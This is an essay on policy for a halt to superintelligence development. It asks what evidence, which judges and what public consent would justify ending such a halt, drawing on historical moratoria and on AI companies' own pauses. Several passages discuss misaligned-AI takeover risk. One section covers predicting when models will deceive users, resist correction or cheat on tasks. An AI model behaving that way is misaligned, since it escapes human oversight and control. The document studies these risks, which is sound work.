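The project also published an alignment roadmap for a company with much less time. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one month to a year. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI could, in principle, do all the remaining safety research and manage the creation of its own successors. The company then pauses and spends most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy. The AI is ready for the handover if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are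 more so. After the handover, the AIs make the strategic decisions.

Under this plan, people at the company only have to know that they can trust their AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. None of them has to understand how to do it. This standard is easier to meet in one respect, because the AI already exists and researchers can test it. But if they misjudge the AI, they may discover the mistake only after the AIs are in charge.

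The authors describe the roadmap as a rough draft and don't claim that any of this is safe. They accept going ahead when the risk is substantial, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They are asking what a company should do if nobody stops the race, not when a halt should end.

Even with much more support, the risk would remain high by the standards of other industries. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance of an AI takeover under plans that assume different levels of political and corporate support. His estimates range from 7% under the best-supported plan to 75% with almost no effort. Even 7% is far above Russell's limit. Someone who reasons this way goes ahead when waiting looks more dangerous, even if no one understands the AI well.

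### More intelligent builders

Yudkowsky has long argued that people should use a halt to make some humans more intelligent, and then let those humans solve alignment. These people would already have human feelings and values, which nobody knows how to give to an AI. He also hopes they would be better at noticing when their own ideas won't work. His condition therefore concerns the builders as well as the theory. Today's researchers might not be able to tell a correct theory of alignment from the wrong ones.

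The enhancement could come from choosing among embryos, editing genes or connecting brains to computers. Choosing embryos is the most developed method, but its effects are modest. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos would add at most about 11.5 IQ points on average, if geneticists could predict intelligence from DNA much better than they could then. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that with the predictions available in 2019 the gain would be about 2.5 points. A halt that waited for such children to grow up and become researchers would have to last for decades.

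Readers of *AI 2040* asked why it gives human enhancement so little attention. One of the AI Futures Project authors replied that enhancement is only one way for the world to prepare, alongside better public debate and reliable lie detectors. Enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence and, being more intelligent, get there sooner.

A critic found the comparison strange, arguing that if everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) higher, the world would probably have options that nobody today can think of. The critic added that present-day people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On this view, they should leave the decision to more intelligent and wiser people, much as you wouldn't make an irreversible choice while drunk or tired. The author answered that raising everyone's IQ that much would be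 almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

A small group of enhanced researchers would be quicker to produce, but would create a political problem because everyone else would have to take their word that superintelligence was safe, perhaps without being able to follow the argument. Trusting them would resemble trusting an AI, though people have much more experience of judging other humans. Scher and colleagues do not mention enhancement in any of the four conditions they suggest for ending the halt.

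### Which scientists, and how many?

The 2025 statement would leave part of the decision to a "broad scientific consensus". Whether one exists may depend heavily on which scientists count. Scher and colleagues estimate that the researchers critical to the most advanced AI probably number in the hundreds. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The first two groups know the systems best, but many of them would profit from ending a halt. Most of the 70,000 don't work on alignment. Far fewer people specialize in it, and some of them might lose their funding if they declared the problem solved.

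A long halt would also change who the experts are. Research into better training methods would be illegal, so many AI researchers would move to other fields or retire. After twenty years, few working scientists would have trained a leading model.

Survey results depend on how the question is asked. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. When the organisers asked about such outcomes in other ways, the share was as high as 51%. About 15% of the people contacted replied, 2,778 in all.

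Counting publications has problems too. The best-known figure for a scientific consensus is that 97% of climate research supports the view that humans are warming the planet. It comes from a 2013 study in which John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About two-thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest agreed. Leaving out the papers that took no position was reasonable for climate science, where authors seldom restate what everyone in the field accepts. But most AI papers have nothing to do with superintelligence, so we could infer very little from their silence about it.

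Even near-unanimity might not be enough. Suppose 95% of experts think a proposed superintelligence carries no risk, and the other 5% put the chance of extinction at one in ten. If a regulator gives every expert equal weight, the average risk is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or one in 200. A vote would count as an overwhelming consensus, but the risk would still be far above any limit that Russell or Kent would accept. A better procedure would ask why the minority disagreed and whether anyone had answered them.

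### Two governments, or one

MIRI's draft leaves the formal decision to an Executive Council led by the United States and China. This is realistic, because the treaty couldn't work without them. But neither government is qualified to judge a theory of alignment. Scher and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body".

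A technical body would advise the Council, with divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and other tasks, but none named for alignment. The Council would appoint the body's director-general for four years and could dismiss them at any time, so a director-general who thought a popular theory was wrong would have to say so to the two governments that could fire them. If both governments were impatient for the economic benefits, their vetoes would be no protection.

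A national regulator, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would be simpler to set up. It could demand evidence from developers and have its own experts examine it, as drug regulators do. But it would have authority only in its own country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. And if an American regulator approved a superintelligence, it would be accepting a risk for everyone on Earth, most of whom can't vote in American elections.

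An international authority would be more representative, but some people fear it more than they fear superintelligence. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected to the 2025 statement partly for this reason. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi takes Ball to be arguing that a prohibition would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Zvi doesn't think those are the only choices. One participant in the exchange pointed out that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power in this way.

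### What would public consent look like?

The 2025 statement also requires "strong public buy-in", and the Future of Life Institute released a poll with it. The Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through a survey panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm weighted the sample to match the population and put the margin of error at 2.2 percentage points.

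The firm defined "Superhuman AI" for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It told them that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, that supporters promise "enormous benefits", and that critics warn of "extreme risks". Respondents rated a list of benefits and a list of risks as reasons for or against development.

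The main question was how such AI should be developed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents thought it should never be developed, and 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% chose answers that the firm classed as ambiguous.

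According to Hardin, the institute's press release combines the first two groups and reports that 64% want no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. But nearly half of those people wanted it never to exist, and the pollster's report doesn't mention scientists when describing the answer the rest chose. The institute's longer summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, does make clear that the 64% includes people who chose "never".

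Max Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure is everyone except the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, so it includes people who weren't sure and the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes.

If the 30% who said "never" in the poll meant it, no proof of safety would win them over, and support could reach at most about 70%. Nobody has specified whether that would count as strong support. People may change their minds after seeing the proof or living through a disaster.

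Some of the answers also conflict. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but slow, heavily regulated development had the most support, so at least some of them must have supported both. This can easily happen when a pollster asks about each policy separately.

Other pollsters have tried to make people weigh the trade-offs. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presented most of its policy questions to 1,007 likely voters as forced choices, pairing each option with the strongest objection to it. Before asking 1,202 adults about autonomous weapons, the University of Maryland gave them briefings and arguments for both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed. After reading these, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning such weapons, down from 81% in 2024. A survey like this would test consent to superintelligence much better than asking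 people about a description that most of them have just read for the first time. A referendum would have more authority, but the statement's signatories didn't ask for one or specify which countries' publics they meant.

The American public might not want to make this decision itself. When the Future of Life Institute polled Americans on who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national regulators a close second. Respondents who knew least about AI put technology companies first.

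### A consensus that could be wrong

If the public defers to the scientists, it matters a great deal whether the scientists are right. MIRI has published two views on this that are hard to reconcile. Its draft treaty suggests that the halt might end when, among other things, there is an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. But on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that even three hundred years of theorising would very likely produce a mistaken consensus.

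Yudkowsky and Soares take their example from astronomy. For well over a thousand years, nearly all astronomers believed that the Sun went round the Earth. Copernicus proposed the opposite in 1543 and convinced few of them. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Jupiter had moons, which plainly didn't circle the Earth, and opinion began to change. They argue that with superintelligence, the equivalent of Galileo's discovery would be a disaster that nobody survived.

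The history is more encouraging than they suggest. Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves round the Sun in an ellipse before Galileo had seen Jupiter's moons. He used measurements that Tycho Brahe had made without a telescope. Kepler had a theory with circular orbits that nearly fitted them, but he rejected it because it was wrong by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. If weaker AIs show similarly small and harmless discrepancies, researchers who take them seriously might correct a false theory of alignment before everything depends on it.

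Scher and colleagues suggest expert agreement as only one of their conditions and never claim that it would be enough alone. The two views are therefore compatible if agreement is necessary but not sufficient. Disagreement among experts would then be a good reason to keep the halt, but agreement would be only a weak reason to end it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think the vital evidence comes from watching an AI become radically more intelligent several times, and nothing on the treaty's list would provide it. If the treaty's technical body gradually raised the limit on training, researchers could predict what each larger model would do and check their predictions before going further. People who expect gradual progress would find a long run of correct predictions persuasive, but Yudkowsky and Soares probably would not.

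MIRI doesn't want to wait for ever either. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could steer it properly. Yudkowsky proposes to address the gap by having smarter people judge the theory. They would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need evidence. Brahe, the best observer of his age, rejected Copernicus's theory partly because he couldn't detect the yearly shift in the stars that a moving Earth should produce. The shift was real, but too small for anyone to measure until the 1830s.

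## Is the standard too vague ever to be declared met?

Many critics of a conditional halt suspect that its supporters would never agree to end it. They make four separate complaints, and a good answer to one may be no answer to the others:

- the conditions have no agreed test
- nobody can show that a system is safe if nobody may build it
- advocates can always ask for more evidence
- a condition that nobody can meet is a permanent ban under another name

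### Conditions without a test

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who opposed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, found its central idea "quite nebulous". He debated it with Max Tegmark in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk. A ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball thought that definition would probably cover systems that people want. He imagined a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and saw nothing inherently dangerous in it.

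Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) finds this vagueness in the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six it lists is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. The evaluator METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether that counts as "greatly". The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems already in use. Its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer who misjudges the boundary risks prosecution.

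Critics tend to treat two kinds of vagueness as one. The bill does not define clearly what it bans, though better drafting could mostly fix that. The 2025 statement is vague about what would end the ban, and a better definition of superintelligence would not fix this.

Tegmark told Ball that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. A company would then have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its system would not cause those harms. In the exchange that Zvi collected, Tegmark also pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds, arguing that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out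 the policy.

Putting the burden of proof on the builder solves part of the problem. A regulator who doesn't know what evidence to ask for can refuse approval until a company offers something convincing. But the experts still have to decide what convinces them. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check claims about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking anyone to prove that it won't crash. He doubted that there were equivalent claims to make about a system that can do almost anything, and I don't think leaving the company to work it out fully answers him.

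A standard can be vague and still work. Criminal courts convict people on proof "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase the 2023 open letter borrowed. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that trial judges need not define it. Federal judges surveyed in 1982 put it at a probability of about 90% on average, but their answers varied widely. Trials still reach an end because the law settles almost everything else, including who sits on the jury, what evidence they hear, how many must agree and who may appeal. The 2025 statement's wording is about as precise as the criminal standard, but there is no designated body to decide whether it has been met.

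People can also know that a standard is unmet before they agree on exactly where it lies. Driving examiners may disagree about how neatly a learner must park, but they would all fail someone who had never driven. The heads of the leading companies admit that they don't understand their systems. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doesn't believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, and he gives this as a reason for many years of slowdown (Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks vagueness is a reason not to start a halt. It would be much less useful twenty years into a halt, if the research had improved and honest experts disagreed about whether it was good enough.

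### Evidence about a system nobody may build

Ball also argued that researchers can't establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that they have to build it to some extent, or at least big parts of it, and study it under constraints. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, which added to his worry about unchecked power. Zvi reports that Ball would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball objected to what he called the "until proven safe" part because he couldn't see how existing research would continue.

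Zvi, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe either. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. That standard is easier to meet than proof, but developers would still need evidence that they had met it.

Nuclear engineers gained much of their understanding from small or partial systems. In 1954, American researchers destroyed a small reactor in Idaho, BORAX-I, to see what a runaway reaction would do. From 1978, others used a 50-megawatt test reactor to study what happens when a cooling pipe breaks. They compared the results with the computer models used for commercial reactors, which produce about 3,000 megawatts of heat. They could apply what they learned to large reactors because they had a theory that connected the two sizes. AI researchers have no such theory, but they are more likely to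 find one if they can experiment.

How much a halt would hinder safety researchers depends on how lawmakers draft it. MIRI's treaty would leave smaller models legal and allow exceptions for safety evaluations. The Sanders–Casar bill, according to Reason, would forbid anyone to develop, fund or even possess a system with any of the six listed traits. Those are the systems that safety researchers most need to examine, so Ball's objection is a good one against this bill.

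Readers of MIRI's draft had a similar argument when it appeared online. One commenter thought the paper blurred the difference between "we need to halt for decades" and "we might need to halt for decades", and accepted only the second. If alignment can be solved sooner, the commenter argued, the pace of research in the meantime matters a great deal. Besides time to think, researchers benefit from money, talent, computing power and smarter AIs, which they can use both as assistants and as the subjects of experiments. The commenter wanted them to work on the most capable models they could study at minimal risk.

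One reply was that the body running the treaty could decide most of this. If a government's safety team couldn't continue without a computing-heavy experiment, it could petition the body, a panel of independent researchers could confirm that there was no alternative, and the body could commission a data centre. Another reply was that a treaty would take at least a year to agree, and more likely three. By then AI would already be about as capable as anyone could safely study, so the argument over slightly stronger models mattered little.

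The paper supports the weaker claim, since it would let leaders shorten the halt. But the commenter had a point about priorities, because governments that expected to wait for decades regardless would have little reason to spend heavily on finishing early.

### Always asking for more

A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met the statement's two conditions. The reader argued that cars, television and mobile phones had all caused moral panics, so the statement looked like an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

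Ball makes a political version of this complaint. He argues that once a regulator can refuse permission, people whose jobs or businesses AI threatens will want it to refuse for their own reasons. A rule against catastrophe could then expand into a ban on models that put anyone out of work. MIRI's draft provides some evidence for this, since it invites leaders to add progress on unemployment to the conditions.

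But good regulators sometimes ask for more. Tegmark gave Shapira the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The actual history is quite different and supports his argument better. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would not approve it. From 1960 she kept returning the application as incomplete. She was worried about nerve damage in patients' hands and feet, and had no test for birth defects in mind. The company complained about the delay, but in November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to the deformities. A reviewer with a fixed checklist might well have approved it.

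Drug companies put up with such demands because the FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, so they can reasonably expect that good enough evidence will eventually win approval. AI developers have no such record to rely on, and some advocates give them little reason for confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even centuries of theorising would probably end in a mistaken consensus, so it is hard to imagine what evidence would satisfy them. The complaint of vagueness applies much less to Stuart Russell, who has proposed a numerical standard.

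### A permanent ban under another name

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He can see a case for a pause lasting several years, but he opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, mainly because its ban on superintelligence is permanent and only an act of Congress could undo it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) also calls the bill naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI and warns that authoritarians could manipulate its rules.

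Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy once they demonstrated "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that there was enough alignment, control and oversight. "High assurance" is about as vague as anything in the 2025 statement, but Aguirre's wording makes clear who has to produce the evidence and what sort of body would judge it. Marcus thinks it would also give companies a reason to do the research.

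Casar has since moved a little in this direction. In November 2026 he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The bill would apply "until we have better control on the situation". That is a condition for lifting the restriction, but he would have to make it much more exact before a court or an agency could use it.

Some advocates of a halt would accept the critics' charge. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued since the 2010s that people can never adequately explain, predict or verify an advanced AI. His reasons are roughly these:

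- **Explanation.** Any account of a large network that is short enough for people to follow leaves something out.
- **Prediction.** Someone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. So nobody less intelligent can predict them all.
- **Verification.** Whoever or whatever checks a proof could be mistaken and needs checking too, and so on without end. Some doubt always remains.

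Each argument rules out perfect explanation, prediction or verification, but a regulator might need much less. An explanation of a car's differential can leave out a great deal and still be useful. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win and make only legal moves, even without being able to predict the moves themselves. Yampolskiy's argument about prediction concerns specific actions, so it doesn't rule out a reliable prediction that an AI will never try to disempower people. The doubt that remains after several independent programs have checked a proof may be extremely small.

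In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt draws a harsher conclusion from Yampolskiy's work. Hunt argues that every safety method will have holes and that a superintelligence will exploit even the smallest, so safety research only encourages companies to carry on. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are good enough. Hunt's argument also assumes that the AI will look for holes. An AI that shared its builders' goals would have no reason to, so the argument assumes that nobody can build such an AI, which is what it was supposed to show.

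Yampolskiy told Hunt that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought it was more like going from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

Others set conditions they hardly expect anyone to meet. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Bishop of Hereford called for an international moratorium until wisdom, love and other virtues could be "woven into machines" that people could also shut down safely (Hansard, 2026). The bishop had just said it was hard to see how an algorithm could capture those virtues.

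For anyone who agrees with Yampolskiy or Hunt, a condition for lifting the ban is mostly a courtesy. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project assumed that the 2025 statement included one as a compromise, to appeal to people like Ball. If nobody can ever meet the condition, proposing a permanent ban would be more honest, and a later legislature could still repeal it if the pessimists turned out to be wrong.

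### Four earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have imposed conditional halts before, and their conditions were often just as loose.

| Moratorium | Condition for ending it | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading | Scientists in the field, then a US funding agency | Most work resumed under safety rules in 1975–76 |
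| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | A new government policy | The US government | Ended in December 2017 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Resolved safety issues and "broad societal consensus" | Nobody in particular | Still unmet at the last international summit, in 2023 |
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | A review by 1990, based on the best scientific advice | Member governments, by a three-quarters vote | Scientists agreed a safe procedure, but the ban stayed |

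In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, including those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until the hazards had been better evaluated or until "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead.

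The scientists had not discovered how dangerous the experiments were, so they relied on the second half of the condition and matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. For some experiments this meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into formal guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The case shows that a vague moratorium can end quickly, but it is weak evidence that a moratorium ends when it should, because the scientists who judged the condition also wanted to get back to work.

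Gain-of-function research changes a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until the government had consulted widely and adopted a policy. Critics and defenders of the research disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 for each year a laboratory did the work. Ron Fouchier, who did such work, calculated that a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

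The consultation didn't settle this. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, and the pause ended the same day. The pause was to last until there was a policy, not until a fact about viruses was established, so the government could end it by writing one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research, again until there was a new policy. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place. That pause could end in the same way.

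The genome-editing condition is the closest to the 2025 statement. Editing the DNA of an embryo for a pregnancy changes what later generations inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington wrote that it would be irresponsible to do this until researchers had resolved the relevant safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They didn't name anyone to judge whether either condition had been met.

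In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. The organisers of the 2023 summit in London still considered such editing unacceptable. They were probably right about safety, since editing can delete large stretches of an embryo's DNA, so the delay doesn't show that anyone changed the standard. But scientists never tested the requirement for consensus. In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues instead proposed a fixed-length moratorium, perhaps five years, after which countries could decide for themselves under certain conditions.

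Whaling is the critics' best case. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision based on the best scientific advice, and to consider other limits by 1990. Its scientific committee then developed a formula for setting catches. The scientists tested it on whale populations simulated over a hundred years, including cases where old records understated the number killed or surveys miscounted the survivors. The formula allowed no catch from a population below 54% of its natural size.

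The committee recommended the procedure, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the procedure the next year, then required an inspection system before any whaling could resume. This requirement was fair, because the Soviet Union had killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them. But members never agreed on a system, and some governments opposed commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were. Lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to resume whaling lost by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the commission the following year.

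The precision of the wording did not decide the outcome in any of these four cases, though four is a small sample. The whaling ban outlasted the most exact test of the four, while the geneticists, whose test was much vaguer, were back at work within two years. The outcome depended more on who judged the condition, whether they wanted it met and how many of them had to agree. Under MIRI's treaty, either the United States or China could block an end to the halt, so the halt might outlast its test, as the whaling ban did, if one of them came to oppose superintelligence on principle.

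In the Lords debate, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath suggested a different model. In 1984 a committee under Mary Warnock recommended that no human embryo be kept alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. According to Hansard, Hunt credited the committee with settling the moral question when embryos could survive for only two days. Everyone could tell whether a laboratory had broken the rule, and it gave the public enough confidence for research to continue. However, the rule is easy to check because it measures time rather than safety. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on computing, which likewise sets a stopping point without establishing what would justify going further.

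### Pauses that companies set for themselves

Evan Hubinger thought AI companies could avoid the problem by stating in advance what would trigger a pause and what would end it. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he defended responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop scaling up its models when they reach certain abilities and to resume only when it meets certain safety targets. He had helped draft Anthropic's policy, which required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

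He accepted that the policies had a gap, since nobody yet knew what would show that a model capable of taking over the world was safe. He hoped that researchers would have tests of understanding by the time companies needed them, and that governments would make the tests compulsory. If the tests didn't exist, companies would be unable to proceed and would have to move people from building models to interpreting them.

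OpenAI has since encountered this gap. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability. In August 2026 the company had early evidence that its Astra model might be at that level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards.

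So a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance helped bring about a real pause, which the 2023 open letter did not. But the framework required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and left that judgement to OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. The company was also rewriting its safety rules at the time, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, so companies as well as campaigners can change the standard they set.

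OpenAI now wants to use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a reactor's safety case, for example, engineers might claim that the core will stay cool after a pipe breaks, divide this into claims about pumps and valves, and attach test results to each. A reviewer can then point to the claim that lacks support, which is more useful than a general sense that the evidence is thin.

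OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause started and ended for practical reasons of containment, which is much easier to check than a model's goals.

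Anthropic had no public test for when to begin or end its delay in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. His explanation, reprinted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Outsiders can't tell from the passing of six weeks whether Anthropic has met its new standard.

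Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes companies can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't specify what would change his mind. Critics ask advocates of a halt what evidence would persuade them to end it, and it seems just as fair to ask Amodei what would persuade him to stop. Lifland welcomed the delay but wanted far more, and the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests it will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days.

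On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

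That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does suggest a way to measure progress. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

P = e^L

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 lowers perplexity from about 7.0 to 6.1, which is roughly the difference in uncertainty between choosing among seven equally likely words and choosing among six. Regulators could use such a drop to decide when to look at a model more closely, but not to determine whether it is safe. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what would count as passing.

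### A test that developers could fail

Developers could make the advocates' standard more concrete by predicting, before they train a model, what it will do. They would register the predictions with an outside body, which would score the results after training. OpenAI registered its forecast of GPT-4's programming score before training finished. In its 2023 technical report, the company said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. None of the written conditions for ending a halt requires registered predictions, though MIRI's condition, a track record of solved problems, comes fairly close.

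Advocates want developers to predict a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, including when it will deceive its users, resist correction or cheat on a task. Developers could copy the answers from a similar model, which is the loophole that Hubinger found. An outside body could make this harder by choosing the situations itself and by asking about changes in training that nobody had tried. It could also require developers to explain how they reached each prediction.

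The scoring is straightforward. If a developer gives each event a probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score over n predictions is

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Developers' predictions can be graded by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of misbehaviour and the outcome (1 if the model misbehaves, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect score is zero. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 out of 200 situations. A developer who knows only the average rate, and gives every situation a 5% chance of misbehaviour, scores 0.0475. That is close to perfect but shows no understanding of the model. Another developer gives 12 situations a 75% chance, and the model misbehaves in nine of them. The developer gives the other 188 a 1% chance, and it misbehaves in one. This developer scores about 0.016. The standard should therefore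 be how much developers improve on predicting the average rate every time, rather than how low their score is.

Developers would then have to repeat the result on larger models, with a bigger jump each time, because a theory that works only for small steps might fail on the last step. A bad surprise would stop the sequence until they could explain it. Even a perfect record wouldn't cover situations that examiners can't create, above all a real chance to seize power. The test could therefore be better at showing that developers weren't ready than that they were.

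Someone would still have to turn the scores into a decision, perhaps outside assessors like those in the AI Futures Project's plan for capping risk. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of keeping existential risk below 1% a month. A risk of 1% a month would add up to about 11% over a year, which Russell would find far too high. Registered predictions would at least give such assessors something to base their estimates on.

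The whaling commission's history suggests that a treaty should also settle in advance what happens once the test is passed. For example, it could require its council to vote within six months and to publish its reasons if the council refused to relax the halt. The council could still refuse, but it would have to name the danger the test had missed, which researchers could then work on.
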